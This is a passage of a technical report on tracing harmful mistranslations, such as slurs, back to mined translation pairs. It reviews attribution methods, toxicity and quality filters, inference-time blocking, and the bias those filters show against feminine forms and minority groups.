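Source contribution estimates how much the model relied on the source sentence when it produced a word. A translation model chooses each word based on the source and on the words it has already written. A method called ALTI+ traces the influence of each of these through the network's layers. For the target word at position t:

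source contribution(t) = Σ r(t, s)

Here r(t, s) is the share of influence that comes from source token s. If the sum is low, the model was mostly continuing its own text, which is a sign of hallucination. The researchers counted a sum below 40% as low.

Among toxic words that corresponded to a descriptor, 45.6% had a source contribution above 40%. The researchers conclude that mistranslation causes a good proportion of added toxicity and that hallucination may contribute to the rest. However, one word's source contribution is weak evidence of how the error arose. Only 54.8% of the non-toxic words were above 40%, so that threshold would also flag nearly half of the harmless words as possible hallucinations. The average source contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others. The difference in medians was statistically significant in 84% of the languages with toxicity, but with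 so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be significant.

The other measurement is stability. The researchers kept the template and descriptor fixed, changed the noun 30 times, and compared the words that the system used for the descriptor. They expressed the variety as Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the translations that use word i. If the system uses the same word all 30 times, G is 0. If it uses a different word every time, G is 0.97. In an invented example, a descriptor becomes the same slur with 28 nouns and two other words with the remaining two, so G is 0.13.

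Translations with both a source contribution below 40% and a Gini impurity above 0.9 were toxic about twice as often as average (0.60% compared with 0.30%). A rule that flags them would select 11.0% of all translations but catch only 22.3% of the toxic ones, and over 99% of its flags would be false alarms. The researchers recommend the rule only for explaining toxicity, not for detecting it.

The rule should also be reversed when looking for harmful correspondences. A model that has learned a slur as the translation of a name should produce it consistently and in response to the source word, so G should be low and the source contribution high. Auditors should start their corpus search with these stable errors. If the toxic words change with every noun, the corpus may not contain a pair that caused them.

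### Searching by words and by gradients

The simplest way to trace an error is to search the corpus for pairs that match the identity term with the slur. Simple searches can compete with much more complicated methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested ways to find the training examples behind a language model's factual answers. Where the examples shared wording with the question, a standard word search called BM25 placed 78% to 87% of them in its top 50 results, while the best gradient method found at most 26%. When the researchers replaced names in the training examples so that the wording no longer matched, BM25 found 24% to 31% and the best gradient method found 50% to 63%. A repeated slur is the easier case, because the auditor already knows both words to search for.

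Gradient methods are useful when the auditor doesn't know what to search for. They are a form of data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a given output. A gradient describes how a small change to each of a model's parameters would change its loss on one example. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also makes the model better at reproducing the other. An auditor can compare the gradient of a bad translation with those of the training pairs:

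influence(z, z′) = average over checkpoints of cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z′))

In this formula, z is a training pair, z′ is the source sentence with its bad translation, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, planted four repeated errors in German–English translation data, for example by changing "August" to "January" or "Germany" to "Italy" in the English. They trained a model on this data, then used influence functions to search for the planted pairs behind its mistakes.

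The whole sentence affects the gradient, so the training pairs with the most similar gradients may share the sentence's topic instead of its error. The researchers therefore subtracted the gradient of a corrected translation from that of the wrong one, which largely cancels what the two have in common. Suppose a model has only two parameters (all the numbers here are invented). The wrong translation's gradient is (5, 3) and the corrected one's is (5, −1), so the difference is (0, 4). A training pair on the same topic without the slur has a gradient of (4, 0), and a pair on another topic with the slur has (−1, 3). The cosine similarity to the wrong translation's gradient is 0.86 for the harmless pair and 0.22 for the slur pair. When the difference is used instead, the similarities are 0 and 0.95.

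In the experiment, the share of planted pairs among the top 1% of results was:

| Gradient used for the search | Source word embeddings only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 84.6% | 50.3% |
| Corrected translation, looking for opposite gradients | 93.0% | 53.1% |
| Wrong minus corrected | 100.0% | 98.7% |

An auditor can usually correct the translation by replacing one word. But Lam and colleagues searched subsets of only about 8,000 to 15,000 pairs, 12% to 50% of which were planted. Finding 120 bad pairs in a million would be much harder.

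The method can also find errors that have no fixed wording. The researchers added 176,004 pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source. When they searched with copied test sentences, copies made up 99.4% of the top tenth of the results, compared with 37% of the data searched, although the sentences contained different words. The method might also find contempt that is worded differently in each pair, but nobody has tested that.

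Lam and colleagues couldn't find a reliable rule for how many results to delete. The scores dropped steeply after the first few pairs and then levelled off, but most of the planted pairs were further down the list. Cutting the list at the largest gap in scores would have removed fewer than five pairs. Their method can give a person a useful list to read, but it isn't ready to delete pairs by itself.

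### Attribution compared with safety classifiers

DATE-LM also tests how well attribution finds unsafe examples in instruction data. Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The attribution methods compared each training example with 10 to 30 known unsafe ones. The researchers repeated the test after adding 66 to 121 safety examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request.

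They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one would get less than 0.01 here. LESS is a gradient method, WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and hidden-state similarity compares the model's internal representations of the examples. The scores are averages over three sets of unsafe examples:

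| Method | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Hidden-state similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

Attribution is competitive when the data contains no safety examples. On one of the three sets, several gradient methods ranked the examples perfectly with a 1-billion-parameter model, slightly ahead of WildGuard. Adding safety examples sharply lowers the attribution methods' scores but barely changes those of the two best classifiers. The attribution methods confuse refusals with harmful answers because both follow the same kind of request and look alike.

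Some training pairs correctly translate a slur as a slur. Lam and colleagues found that gradients from a model's output layer respond strongly to shared target sentences, even when the source sentences are unrelated. An auditor who uses those gradients to trace a slur could therefore delete faithful translations along with bad ones. Gradients from the source embeddings should be safer because they depend more on the source sentence, but someone still has to check both sides of each pair.

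The choice of search example also affects the results. When Jiao and colleagues searched with a model's own unsafe answers instead of known unsafe examples, the gradient methods' scores fell to about 0.006 on one set, no better than chance. Lam and colleagues had more success searching with their model's own mistakes, perhaps because each contained one specific wrong word.

Computing time is another limit. LESS took 9 GPU hours to process about 10,000 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million conversations would take 900 GPU hours, although sentence pairs are usually shorter and should take less time. It makes sense to narrow the corpus with a word search first.

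### Training a model to name its source

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, propose building the tracing into the model. During training, the model sees each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special debug marker comes before the question, and a tag naming the source dataset follows the answer. Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_standard + β · L_debug

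where β sets the weight of the tagged examples. A developer can later add the marker to any question to get an answer with a source tag. Without the marker, the model answers normally.

DebugLM trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on five datasets in two stages. On new questions, the models' tags named the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the text, did better, at 98.0% and 98.6%. But DebugLM needs no second model, and its tags remained mostly accurate when the answer was a single multiple-choice letter, which gives a text search almost nothing to match.

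It can also combine sources. When a question needed facts from two separately tagged sources, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten generated answers more than 99% of the time. This measure is lenient because it doesn't penalise additional wrong tags.

A developer can also tell the model to refuse anything associated with one dataset. A model told to do this refused nearly all questions from that dataset and almost none from the others. In translation, this might work as an emergency measure during retraining, but it would also block correct translations from the same source.

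The datasets were easy to tell apart because they had distinct subjects, such as medical questions and invented authors. Two mining runs over similar websites would be much harder to separate. But the method also worked with finer labels, including 199 tags for individual authors, so a developer could try one tag per mining run or large website. It can't identify a particular pair or help with a model that is already trained. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

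The tag is the model's learned prediction. The tests compare it with the dataset the question came from, not with what happens when a developer removes that dataset. Suppose a slur came from a general web corpus, but the sentence resembles one in a medical dataset. The model could output the medical dataset's tag, which would misidentify the cause.

### What counts as proof

A matching pair shows that the model could have learned the error from the training data, and a high gradient score or a source tag makes it more likely that a particular pair or dataset was responsible. None of these methods proves the cause, so the developer has to retrain the model without the suspected data and see whether the error disappears.

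Removing pairs one at a time takes a lot of compute and gives misleading results. If 120 pairs teach the same slur, the model will probably still learn it from the other 119 after one is removed, so no single pair will appear responsible. The developer should remove them as a group.

A control is just as important, because two training runs can differ by chance. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 most suspicious examples from their instruction data and retrained. Removing LESS's choices left fewer unsafe responses than removing WildGuard's in all nine comparisons, even though WildGuard had been better at finding unsafe examples on average. But on one test, Pythia's share of the worst responses rose from 38.7% to 42.0% after LESS's choices were removed. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 60.0% to 74.0% after a removal based on hidden-state similarity, which had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly.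 Removing harmful examples shouldn't make a model worse, so some of these differences are probably noise.

Their results for planted false facts are more convincing. They took questions to which Llama 3.1 8B had consistently given the planted answer, removed ten suspect training examples for every correct answer they had replaced in the training data, and retrained. The model still gave the planted answer 27.3% of the time when the examples were selected with BM25, but only 1.0% when they were selected with a method based on gradient similarity. But they report no runs that removed examples at random. Since they had selected questions that the original model always got wrong, some improvement might have occurred after any retraining.

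For a harmful correspondence, a good experiment would train several models on each of four versions of the corpus. For the invented corpus in which 120 of the 400 pairs with a group's name contain an unmatched slur, tests on 200 sentences per model might give these results (also invented):

| Training data | Test sentences with the slur, in three runs |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 19%, 22%, 20% |
| Without the 120 suspect pairs | 0%, 1%, 0% |
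| Without 120 random pairs that don't contain the name | 21%, 18%, 20% |
| Suspect pairs kept, with the slur corrected | 0%, 0%, 1% |

The random pairs must not include correct pairs for the name, because removing 120 of those would raise the slur's share from 30% to 43% and could make the error worse. The last version tests whether the slur itself, rather than something else in those sentences, caused the error. The evidence that the 120 pairs cause the error is stronger if planting them in a clean corpus, as Xu and colleagues did with invented mistranslations, also produces it.

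Few developers will train a large system a dozen times to explain why it produces one slur, but they can run the experiment on a smaller model. The result is reasonable evidence if the smaller model makes the same error when trained on the full corpus. Developers can correct plainly wrong pairs without proving what caused the error, but they need proof before claiming to have found the cause.

If the error persists after retraining without the suspect pairs, the search may have missed pairs with other spellings, or the model may have learned the association from ordinary English text. Retraining has to start from a version of the model that was never trained on the suspect pairs.

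## Which filters work on mined translation pairs

Once an auditor has traced a harmful match, a developer can delete the pairs that caused it. Filters apply a rule to every pair, so they can also remove bad pairs that no search has found. The best test of a filter is to train one model on the original pairs and another on the filtered ones, then compare their translations. By that test, the strongest evidence supports deleting every pair in which one side has more toxic words than the other. Filters for language, similarity and spelling often improve average translation quality a lot, but the experiments that tested them did not count toxic translations.

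### Deleting pairs with unequal toxicity

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained four small systems to translate from English into each of eight languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. They trained the first on unfiltered pairs. For the second, they used a lenient filter that removed pairs whose two sides differed by more than one toxic item. For the third, they used a strict filter that removed pairs with any difference in the number of toxic items. They trained the fourth only on pairs with no toxic items on either side, an extreme version included for reference.

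They counted toxic translations with the ETOX wordlists and measured quality in chrF on about 1,000 ordinary sentences. (They don't name the sentences behind the toxicity counts, but several counts exceed 1,000, so they probably used HolisticBias.)

| Target language | Toxic, no filter | Toxic, lenient filter | Toxic, strict filter | Toxic, no toxic pairs | chrF, no filter | chrF, strict filter |
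|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 | 46.4 | 62.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
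| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 | 48.2 | 48.3 |

The strict filter cut the count by at least 81% in every language, including 98% in Kinyarwanda and 89% in both Basque and Spanish. Except in French, chrF changed by half a point or less.

The lenient filter did much less. It halved the Spanish count, but the Basque and Persian counts rose by about a fifth. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one system per language and filter. The lenient filter probably did less because it keeps pairs whose two sides differ by only one toxic item, such as a neutral name matched with a single slur. Meta's developers had proposed the lenient version because wordlist detectors are more often right when they find several toxic items. For training data, these results favor the strict version, even though it deletes more good pairs by mistake.

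A serious weakness is that the same wordlists were used for both filtering and scoring. In the invented corpus, 120 of a name's 400 pairs have an unmatched slur and another 30 have a slur on both sides. Suppose the wordlist contains only one inflected form of the slur, which accounts for 30 of the 120. The strict filter deletes those 30 unmatched pairs and leaves 90. The slur still appears in 90 of the 340 remaining pairs with a neutral source, or 26%, compared with 32% before. But a test with the same wordlist might find no toxicity, because the list lacks the other forms.

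The unfiltered French system scored 46.4 in chrF, while all three filtered ones scored about 63. No other language shows a gap like this, and the researchers don't explain it. If the unfiltered system's training went wrong, its count of 7,168 toxic translations may be inflated. The strict filter's 966 is still a large improvement, because the lenient filter's system had normal quality and produced 6,071. Oddly, the system trained without any toxic pairs produced more toxic translations than the strict filter's system.

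The chrF scores don't measure whether the filtered systems still translate insults faithfully. The scores barely changed even for the systems trained on data with no listed toxic words, presumably because the test sentences contain almost none.

### A lenient filter inside a larger pipeline

The developers of Meta's 200-language system had already tried toxicity filtering as one step in a longer pipeline. The other steps checked similarity scores, sentence lengths and languages, and removed duplicates. The toxicity step was of the lenient kind. The researchers trained systems for ten translation directions on data from before and after filtering. These are the five from English, with quality in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words:

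| Target language | Training pairs, in millions | chrF++ | Toxic items in the translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samoan | 7.3 → 3.8 | 48.7 → 49.4 | 33 → 22 |
| Southern Sotho | 10.2 → 6.2 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 9 → 6 |
| Twi | 7.1 → 2.9 | 35.7 → 36.7 | 138 → 136 |
| Umbundu | 1.2 → 0.8 | 13.1 → 23.3 | 1 → 0 |
| Venetian | 8.1 → 3.8 | 37.7 → 40.6 | 14 → 22 |

Quality improved in four of the five, but the total number of toxic items fell only from 195 to 186. In the five directions into English, the number fell from 13 to 11. The developers concluded that the pipeline tends to reduce toxicity, but such small changes are weak evidence for that.

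The Twi count probably reflects the wordlist more than the training data. When Costa-jussà and colleagues translated HolisticBias into Twi, most of the words that ETOX flagged corresponded to part of the sentence template, usually the harmless word "think". If the list includes an ordinary Twi word, filtering the pairs won't stop a system from using that word correctly.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the eight-language one. The pipeline removed around half the data for several reasons, so nobody can tell what the toxicity step contributed. The test also used formal sentences, which rarely trigger added toxicity.

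### Checking the language again

Mining software often mislabels languages. Checking the labels again with a better classifier can remove bad pairs, but it can also discard many good ones. The 2021 audit of web corpora tested this on CCAligned, using its volunteers' labels as the answer key. An older classifier, CLD3, did badly, with an average precision of 40.6%. In the corpora where less than half of the sample was correct, filtering with a newer transformer-based classifier raised the median share of correct pairs from 13.8% to 43.9%, but lost 77.5% of the correct pairs.

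A single corpus of 10,000 pairs with exactly those figures would start with 1,380 correct pairs and end with about 310, alongside nearly 400 bad ones. Some languages did better. The correct share rose from 8% to 80% in Lingala and from 2% to 33% in Oromo, but each lost half of its correct sentences. The researchers thought the remaining 3,000 sentences in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo would probably be too few to build anything useful.

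The researchers did not retrain a model on the filtered pairs. In principle, a language filter could remove harmful matches that come from mislabelled text in a neighboring language, but these pairs are among the most likely to get through. It also cannot catch a slur written in the right language.

A filter can strengthen a harmful match by deleting many correct pairs. In an invented example, a rare name has 20 correct pairs and 10 with a slur. If the filter deletes 15 of the correct pairs and 3 of the slur pairs, the slur's share rises from 33% to 58%. An auditor should therefore recount the pairs for each identity term after any filtering.

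### Similarity rankings and simple rules

Developers often rank pairs by the similarity of their sentence vectors and train on the highest-ranked ones. The results depend heavily on which encoder produces the vectors. Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025) found this for English, Sinhala and Tamil in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*. They ranked CCMatrix and CCAligned pairs with three encoders, trained a system on the top 100,000 pairs from each ranking, and compared the translations.

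For CCMatrix pairs in English and Sinhala, the translation system scored 30.8 chrF++ when LASER3 ranked its training pairs, 14.5 with LaBSE and 5.6 with XLM-R. XLM-R ranked many short pairs highest, often with the same numbers, acronyms or web addresses on both sides. This copied text makes the two sides extremely similar, but a system learns nothing about Sinhala from it.

The researchers then applied simple rules before ranking. They removed duplicates, sentences of fewer than five words, text that a language classifier didn't confidently recognise, and pairs with suspicious proportions, such as too few alphabetic words. The table gives chrF++ before and after the best combination of rules:

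| Corpus and languages | LASER3 | XLM-R | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCMatrix, English to Sinhala | 30.8 → 36.1 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 14.5 → 33.9 |
| CCAligned, English to Sinhala | 32.3 → 36.3 | 19.4 → 35.7 | 27.6 → 35.7 |
| CCMatrix, English to Tamil | 19.0 → 30.7 | 5.9 → 23.4 | 14.2 → 31.8 |
| CCAligned, English to Tamil | 40.1 → 43.5 | 17.4 → 41.7 | 26.0 → 42.0 |
| CCMatrix, Sinhala to Tamil | 31.1 → 32.6 | 31.0 → 32.7 | 31.6 → 32.3 |
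| CCAligned, Sinhala to Tamil | 35.4 → 36.8 | 36.0 → 36.9 | 35.8 → 37.5 |

The best combination of filters varied, and choosing it after seeing the scores slightly overstates the gains, but most of the improvements in translation from English are far too large to be explained by that choice. In CCAligned, much of the improvement came from language identification. When pairs were ranked with XLM-R for English to Tamil, adding language identification alone raised the score from 17.4 to 38.0. Losing correct pairs mattered less here than in the 2021 test because the researchers always had enough left to fill a training set of 100,000.

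Professional translators also judged 100 pairs from each training set before and after the rules were applied. Their results show why an auditor shouldn't rely on the chrF++ gains. In the XLM-R ranking of CCMatrix for English and Tamil, untranslated text fell from 84% of the pairs to 8% and correct pairs rose from 9% to 35%, but pairs with translation errors rose from 6% to 56%. The rules removed most of the untranslated text from the top of the ranking, and mostly real sentences with wrong translations replaced it.

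That was the most extreme case, but the share of mistranslated pairs rose in 11 of the 18 comparisons, including eight of the nine for CCMatrix. The system's score could still rise because copied text lowers average quality much more than scattered misalignments do, as Khayrallah and Koehn's noise experiments showed. For a harm audit, mistranslations matter more than copied text, because a fluent sentence with the wrong word for a group can insult people and a copied product code can't.

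One of the rules may directly help with harmful matches. Fernando and colleagues compared sentences after removing numbers and punctuation, and also looked for repeated sequences of four to seven words. This should catch many template sentences that ordinary deduplication misses. If a template includes a slur, the rule would delete most copies of that template, but it would do little about a slur that recurs in otherwise unrelated sentences. The researchers did not measure toxicity, so this benefit is untested.

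### A matched comparison in Belarusian

Retraining experiments are easier to interpret when the filtered and unfiltered data are the same size. Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues (2026), in *ReMova*, kept the sizes equal in their experiments on English-to-Belarusian translation. Their pipeline repairs damaged characters, corrects common misspellings, checks the language, marks near-duplicates and measures how many words a Belarusian spellchecker rejects. A quality estimation model called BLASER then scores most of the remaining pairs.

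The pipeline kept 6,749 of the 8,980 pairs of volunteers' sentences from Tatoeba. It dropped 1,081 because they were too short, 692 for spelling, 231 as duplicates, 204 for low quality scores and 23 for language or length. The researchers set a lower quality threshold for film subtitles because even faithful subtitle translations got low BLASER scores, and a single threshold would have removed most of the conversational text.

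They fine-tuned three models on the cleaned data, and again on unfiltered data with the same total size and the same proportion from each source. The scores are in BLEU:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion parameters | 27.24 | 29.23 | 31.22 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 25.23 | 27.78 | 31.40 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 24.98 | 28.25 | 32.63 |

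Cleaning added 1.99 to 4.38 points. For the two Gemma models, this gain was larger than the gain from training on unfiltered data. Training on unfiltered data lowered TranslateGemma's score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, from 89.6 to 87.3, while training on cleaned data raised it to 90.0.

This is good evidence that cleaning still matters for recent language models. It doesn't isolate the effect of deleting pairs, because the pipeline also corrected text. Pilinka and colleagues did no statistical tests or thorough human evaluation, though the gains are consistent across all three models.

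They didn't measure toxicity either, and the sentences in their test set, BOUQuET, rarely trigger it. A correctly spelled slur in a fluent sentence could pass every step of the pipeline, and the scores in the table would be just as good.

### Newer scoring models without retraining

Newer encoders and quality estimation models might make better filters, but a benchmark score can't establish that. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared four encoders and nine quality estimation models, but didn't train a translation system on the pairs they would select.

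The encoders had to find each sentence's translation among the other sentences in a test set. Harrier, a Microsoft model, did best on average but came first in only 3,047 of 6,654 translation directions. The quality estimation models scored professional translations in 41,412 directions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a good model should give scores close to 1. In 18.3% of the directions, even the highest-scoring model gave an average below 0.5. A developer who set a threshold of 0.5 in those directions could throw away much of the best data.

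Averaging the nine models' scores didn't help, because the weak models dragged down the strong ones. The researchers instead recommend choosing a model and threshold for each translation direction. Knowledge of the target language seems to matter most. One small Qwen model averaged 0.650 when its documentation listed only the target language as supported, and 0.411 when it listed only the source.

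The quality estimation test also included no bad translations. A model that gave every pair a perfect score would win the test but be useless as a filter. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores professional translations highly won't necessarily reject poor web translations. Before using a model to filter out harmful matches, a developer could take correct pairs, replace the neutral names with slurs, and check whether the scores drop. Quality scores can also differ by grammatical gender, which is another reason to test the model on sentences about people.

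### Blocking toxic words during translation

All of these filters require retraining the model. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) introduced MinTox, which works on a model that is already trained. The model translates as usual, and a wordlist detector checks the result. If the detector finds a toxic word, it checks the source too. If the source contains no toxic words, the model translates the sentence again, discarding any candidate that contains the toxic word from the first translation.

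On the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's 200-language system, MinTox reduced the share of toxic translations on HolisticBias from 0.407% to 0.030%, averaged over 144 target languages. Estimated quality on the same dataset fell from 3.99 to 3.73. ReSeToX, an earlier method that adjusts the model's attention during translation, only reduced the toxic share to 0.232%. On ordinary sentences, MinTox cut toxicity by 94% and lowered BLEU from 17.96 to 17.29. It worked less well for spoken output, removing between 24% and 54% of the toxicity, because later stages of the system turn the text into speech without checking it.

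These numbers have the same weakness as the data-filtering results, since wordlists both trigger the ban and score the outcome. Native speakers did check some translations from SeamlessM4T, a speech translation system, but only for sentences that the detector had flagged before the ban. In Catalan, confirmed toxic translations fell from 231 to 21. In Spanish, they fell from 826 to 59, but the speakers found another 17 that the detector had missed, most of which contained an animal name used as an insult.

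Most of the remaining Catalan cases involved a single word. Translation models build words from fragments, and MinTox had banned only one combination of fragments for that word, so the model produced it from different ones. Banning the entire wordlist from the start removed more toxicity, but it lowered BLEU by 0.5 to 1.0 points in a preliminary test and took more computation.

Removing a toxic word doesn't always make the translation correct. For "stocky girl", the Spanish output changed from "stupid" to the correct "robust". For "hearing-impaired girl", the Catalan output changed from a vulgar phrase to nonsense containing the English word "herring". In Russian, "I'm not a mute girl" first came out as "I'm not a dumb girl" and then as "I'm not a deaf girl". No wordlist would flag that last sentence, but it names the wrong disability.

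The effect of banning a slur from a model's output probably depends on the training pairs. If the model gives the slur a probability of 71% and the correct name most of the rest, the ban should usually produce the correct name. If the model has seen almost no correct pairs for that name, the next candidate could be anything, including an insult that isn't on the ban list. Similarly, filtering out bad pairs can't teach a model a correct translation that is missing from the corpus.

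The two methods also miss different errors. Suppose a source sentence contains a swear word and a group's neutral name, and the translation contains the swear word and a slur. MinTox won't act, because the source is already toxic. The strict filter would delete the same two sentences as a training pair, because one side has two toxic items and the other has one. Neither method would detect a slur that replaced the swear word, because each side would still have one toxic item. They would also miss a change from "Palestinian" to "terrorist" if the list didn't include "terrorist".

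Blocking is the better emergency measure, since a developer can add a word to the blocklist within minutes of a complaint. But the model keeps the association, so the slur can return if another developer fine-tunes the model or uses it as a teacher without the blocklist. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 study of English language models, offers some evidence for using both methods. Filtering the training text reduced toxicity, and filtering the output reduced it further.

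For a translation system, it makes sense to block the slur immediately, then filter the pairs and retrain. The developer should test the new model with the block switched off, because the block could hide the slur if the model still produces it.

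## What filters miss and what they wrongly remove

A filter meant to protect a group can make the data about that group worse. The invented corpus of one million pairs has 370 pairs with a group's name and a neutral source, of which 250 are correct and 120 have a slur in the translation. Suppose a toxicity classifier associates the correct name with abuse, because people often insult the group online, but doesn't detect the local slur. If it deletes 100 of the correct pairs and 12 of those with the slur, the share of pairs with the slur rises from 32% to 42%.

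A count of toxic translations or an average quality score won't show how many correct pairs a filter removed. Several studies have examined these wrongful removals, mostly by measuring which text a filter would reject.

### Lower scores for feminine translations

English sentences about "the academic" often don't reveal the person's gender, but an Italian translator usually has to choose a masculine or a feminine form. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether quality estimation models score one form higher than the other, using pairs of professional translations that differ only in the words that mark gender. When the English doesn't indicate gender, both versions are equally good and should get the same score.

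The researchers tested 11 models on translations from English into eight languages. Nearly all scored the masculine version significantly higher in nearly every language. Most also scored gender-neutral wordings lower than gendered ones.

The differences in score are usually small, but a cut-off can turn them into a large difference in which translations are kept. If a masculine translation scores 0.82 and its feminine counterpart scores 3% less, a cut-off of 0.8 keeps only the masculine one. In the researchers' example, which scores English–Italian pairs with CometKiwi 23 XXL, the same cut-off would keep 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

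Suppose a corpus contains 520 feminine and 480 masculine translations of an occupation name. At the Italian survival rates, about 328 feminine and 360 masculine translations would remain after filtering, so a system that picks the most likely translation would switch from the feminine form to the masculine one. If only 200 of the 1,000 translations had been feminine, their share would fall from 20% to 17%, and the system would choose the masculine form with or without filtering.

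The researchers also tested sentences that do reveal the person's gender, where only one version is right. They counted an error whenever a model failed to score the right version higher. The ratios below are the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men, so 1.70 means the error rate was 70% higher for women. In the last two columns, the clue to the person's gender was in the previous sentence, which the models received in translation.

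| Model | Errors, clue in the same sentence | Ratio, women to men | Errors, clue in the previous sentence | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 19% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 24% | 7.03 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | not tested | not tested |

CometKiwi 23 XXL made the fewest errors and was slightly more accurate for women when the clue to gender was in the same sentence, but its scores produced the 12-point gap in Italian. A developer who tested it only on sentences with "he" or "she" would have missed that gap.

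Zaranis and colleagues didn't train a translation system on the filtered pairs, so the effect on a finished system is unknown. They did use two of the models to select the best of 50 candidate translations for sentences with no gender clue. On their measure, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 without this step, 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL, so most of the imbalance came from the translation model itself.

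Equal scores are also not the right goal for every language. The developers of GAMBIT+, a newer test with gender-ambiguous occupations, also report a general preference for masculine forms. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises the Icelandic part of that test because Icelandic has few pairs of job titles that differ only in gender. In one list of 394 Icelandic occupations, 381 were masculine nouns, which are also grammatically correct for women.

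### Harmless text about minority groups

Toxicity classifiers make a related mistake with identity terms. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech and flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed hate speech that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Toxicity classifiers could also miss a mined pair that adds a stereotype without a slur.

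Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured whose mentions such filters remove. They identified people named in about half a million English web pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and applied two wordlists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. With every wordlist and toxicity classifier, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women. For instance, a list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

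Some of these deletions may be reasonable, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Others are clearly mistakes, such as those caused by the phrase "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for a hate-speech wordlist.

A follow-up audit, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues' *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), compared four filters for training data with three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a system is in use. It reports how often they flagged sentences that mention transgender or cisgender people:

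| Filter or guardrail | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual wordlist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hate-speech wordlist | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They show a difference between the groups, but not the share of all web text about transgender people that a filter would remove. The hate-speech wordlist is the exception because it has no terms specific to transgender people, so it would also miss slurs against them.

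Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken flags may be lower in ordinary web text.

Whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 posts by people with non-binary pronouns and replaced the slur in each with several others. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting sentences harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author didn't.

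When the researchers assumed the author belonged to the group, only 18% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful by the annotators' standard. Telling the model who the author was and giving it worked examples raised that to 31%. Current models would probably do better, but mined pairs rarely come with information about the author. A filter that deletes flagged sentences also deletes examples of how to translate a reclaimed word without turning it into an insult.

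### Quality filters that reward Wikipedia's style

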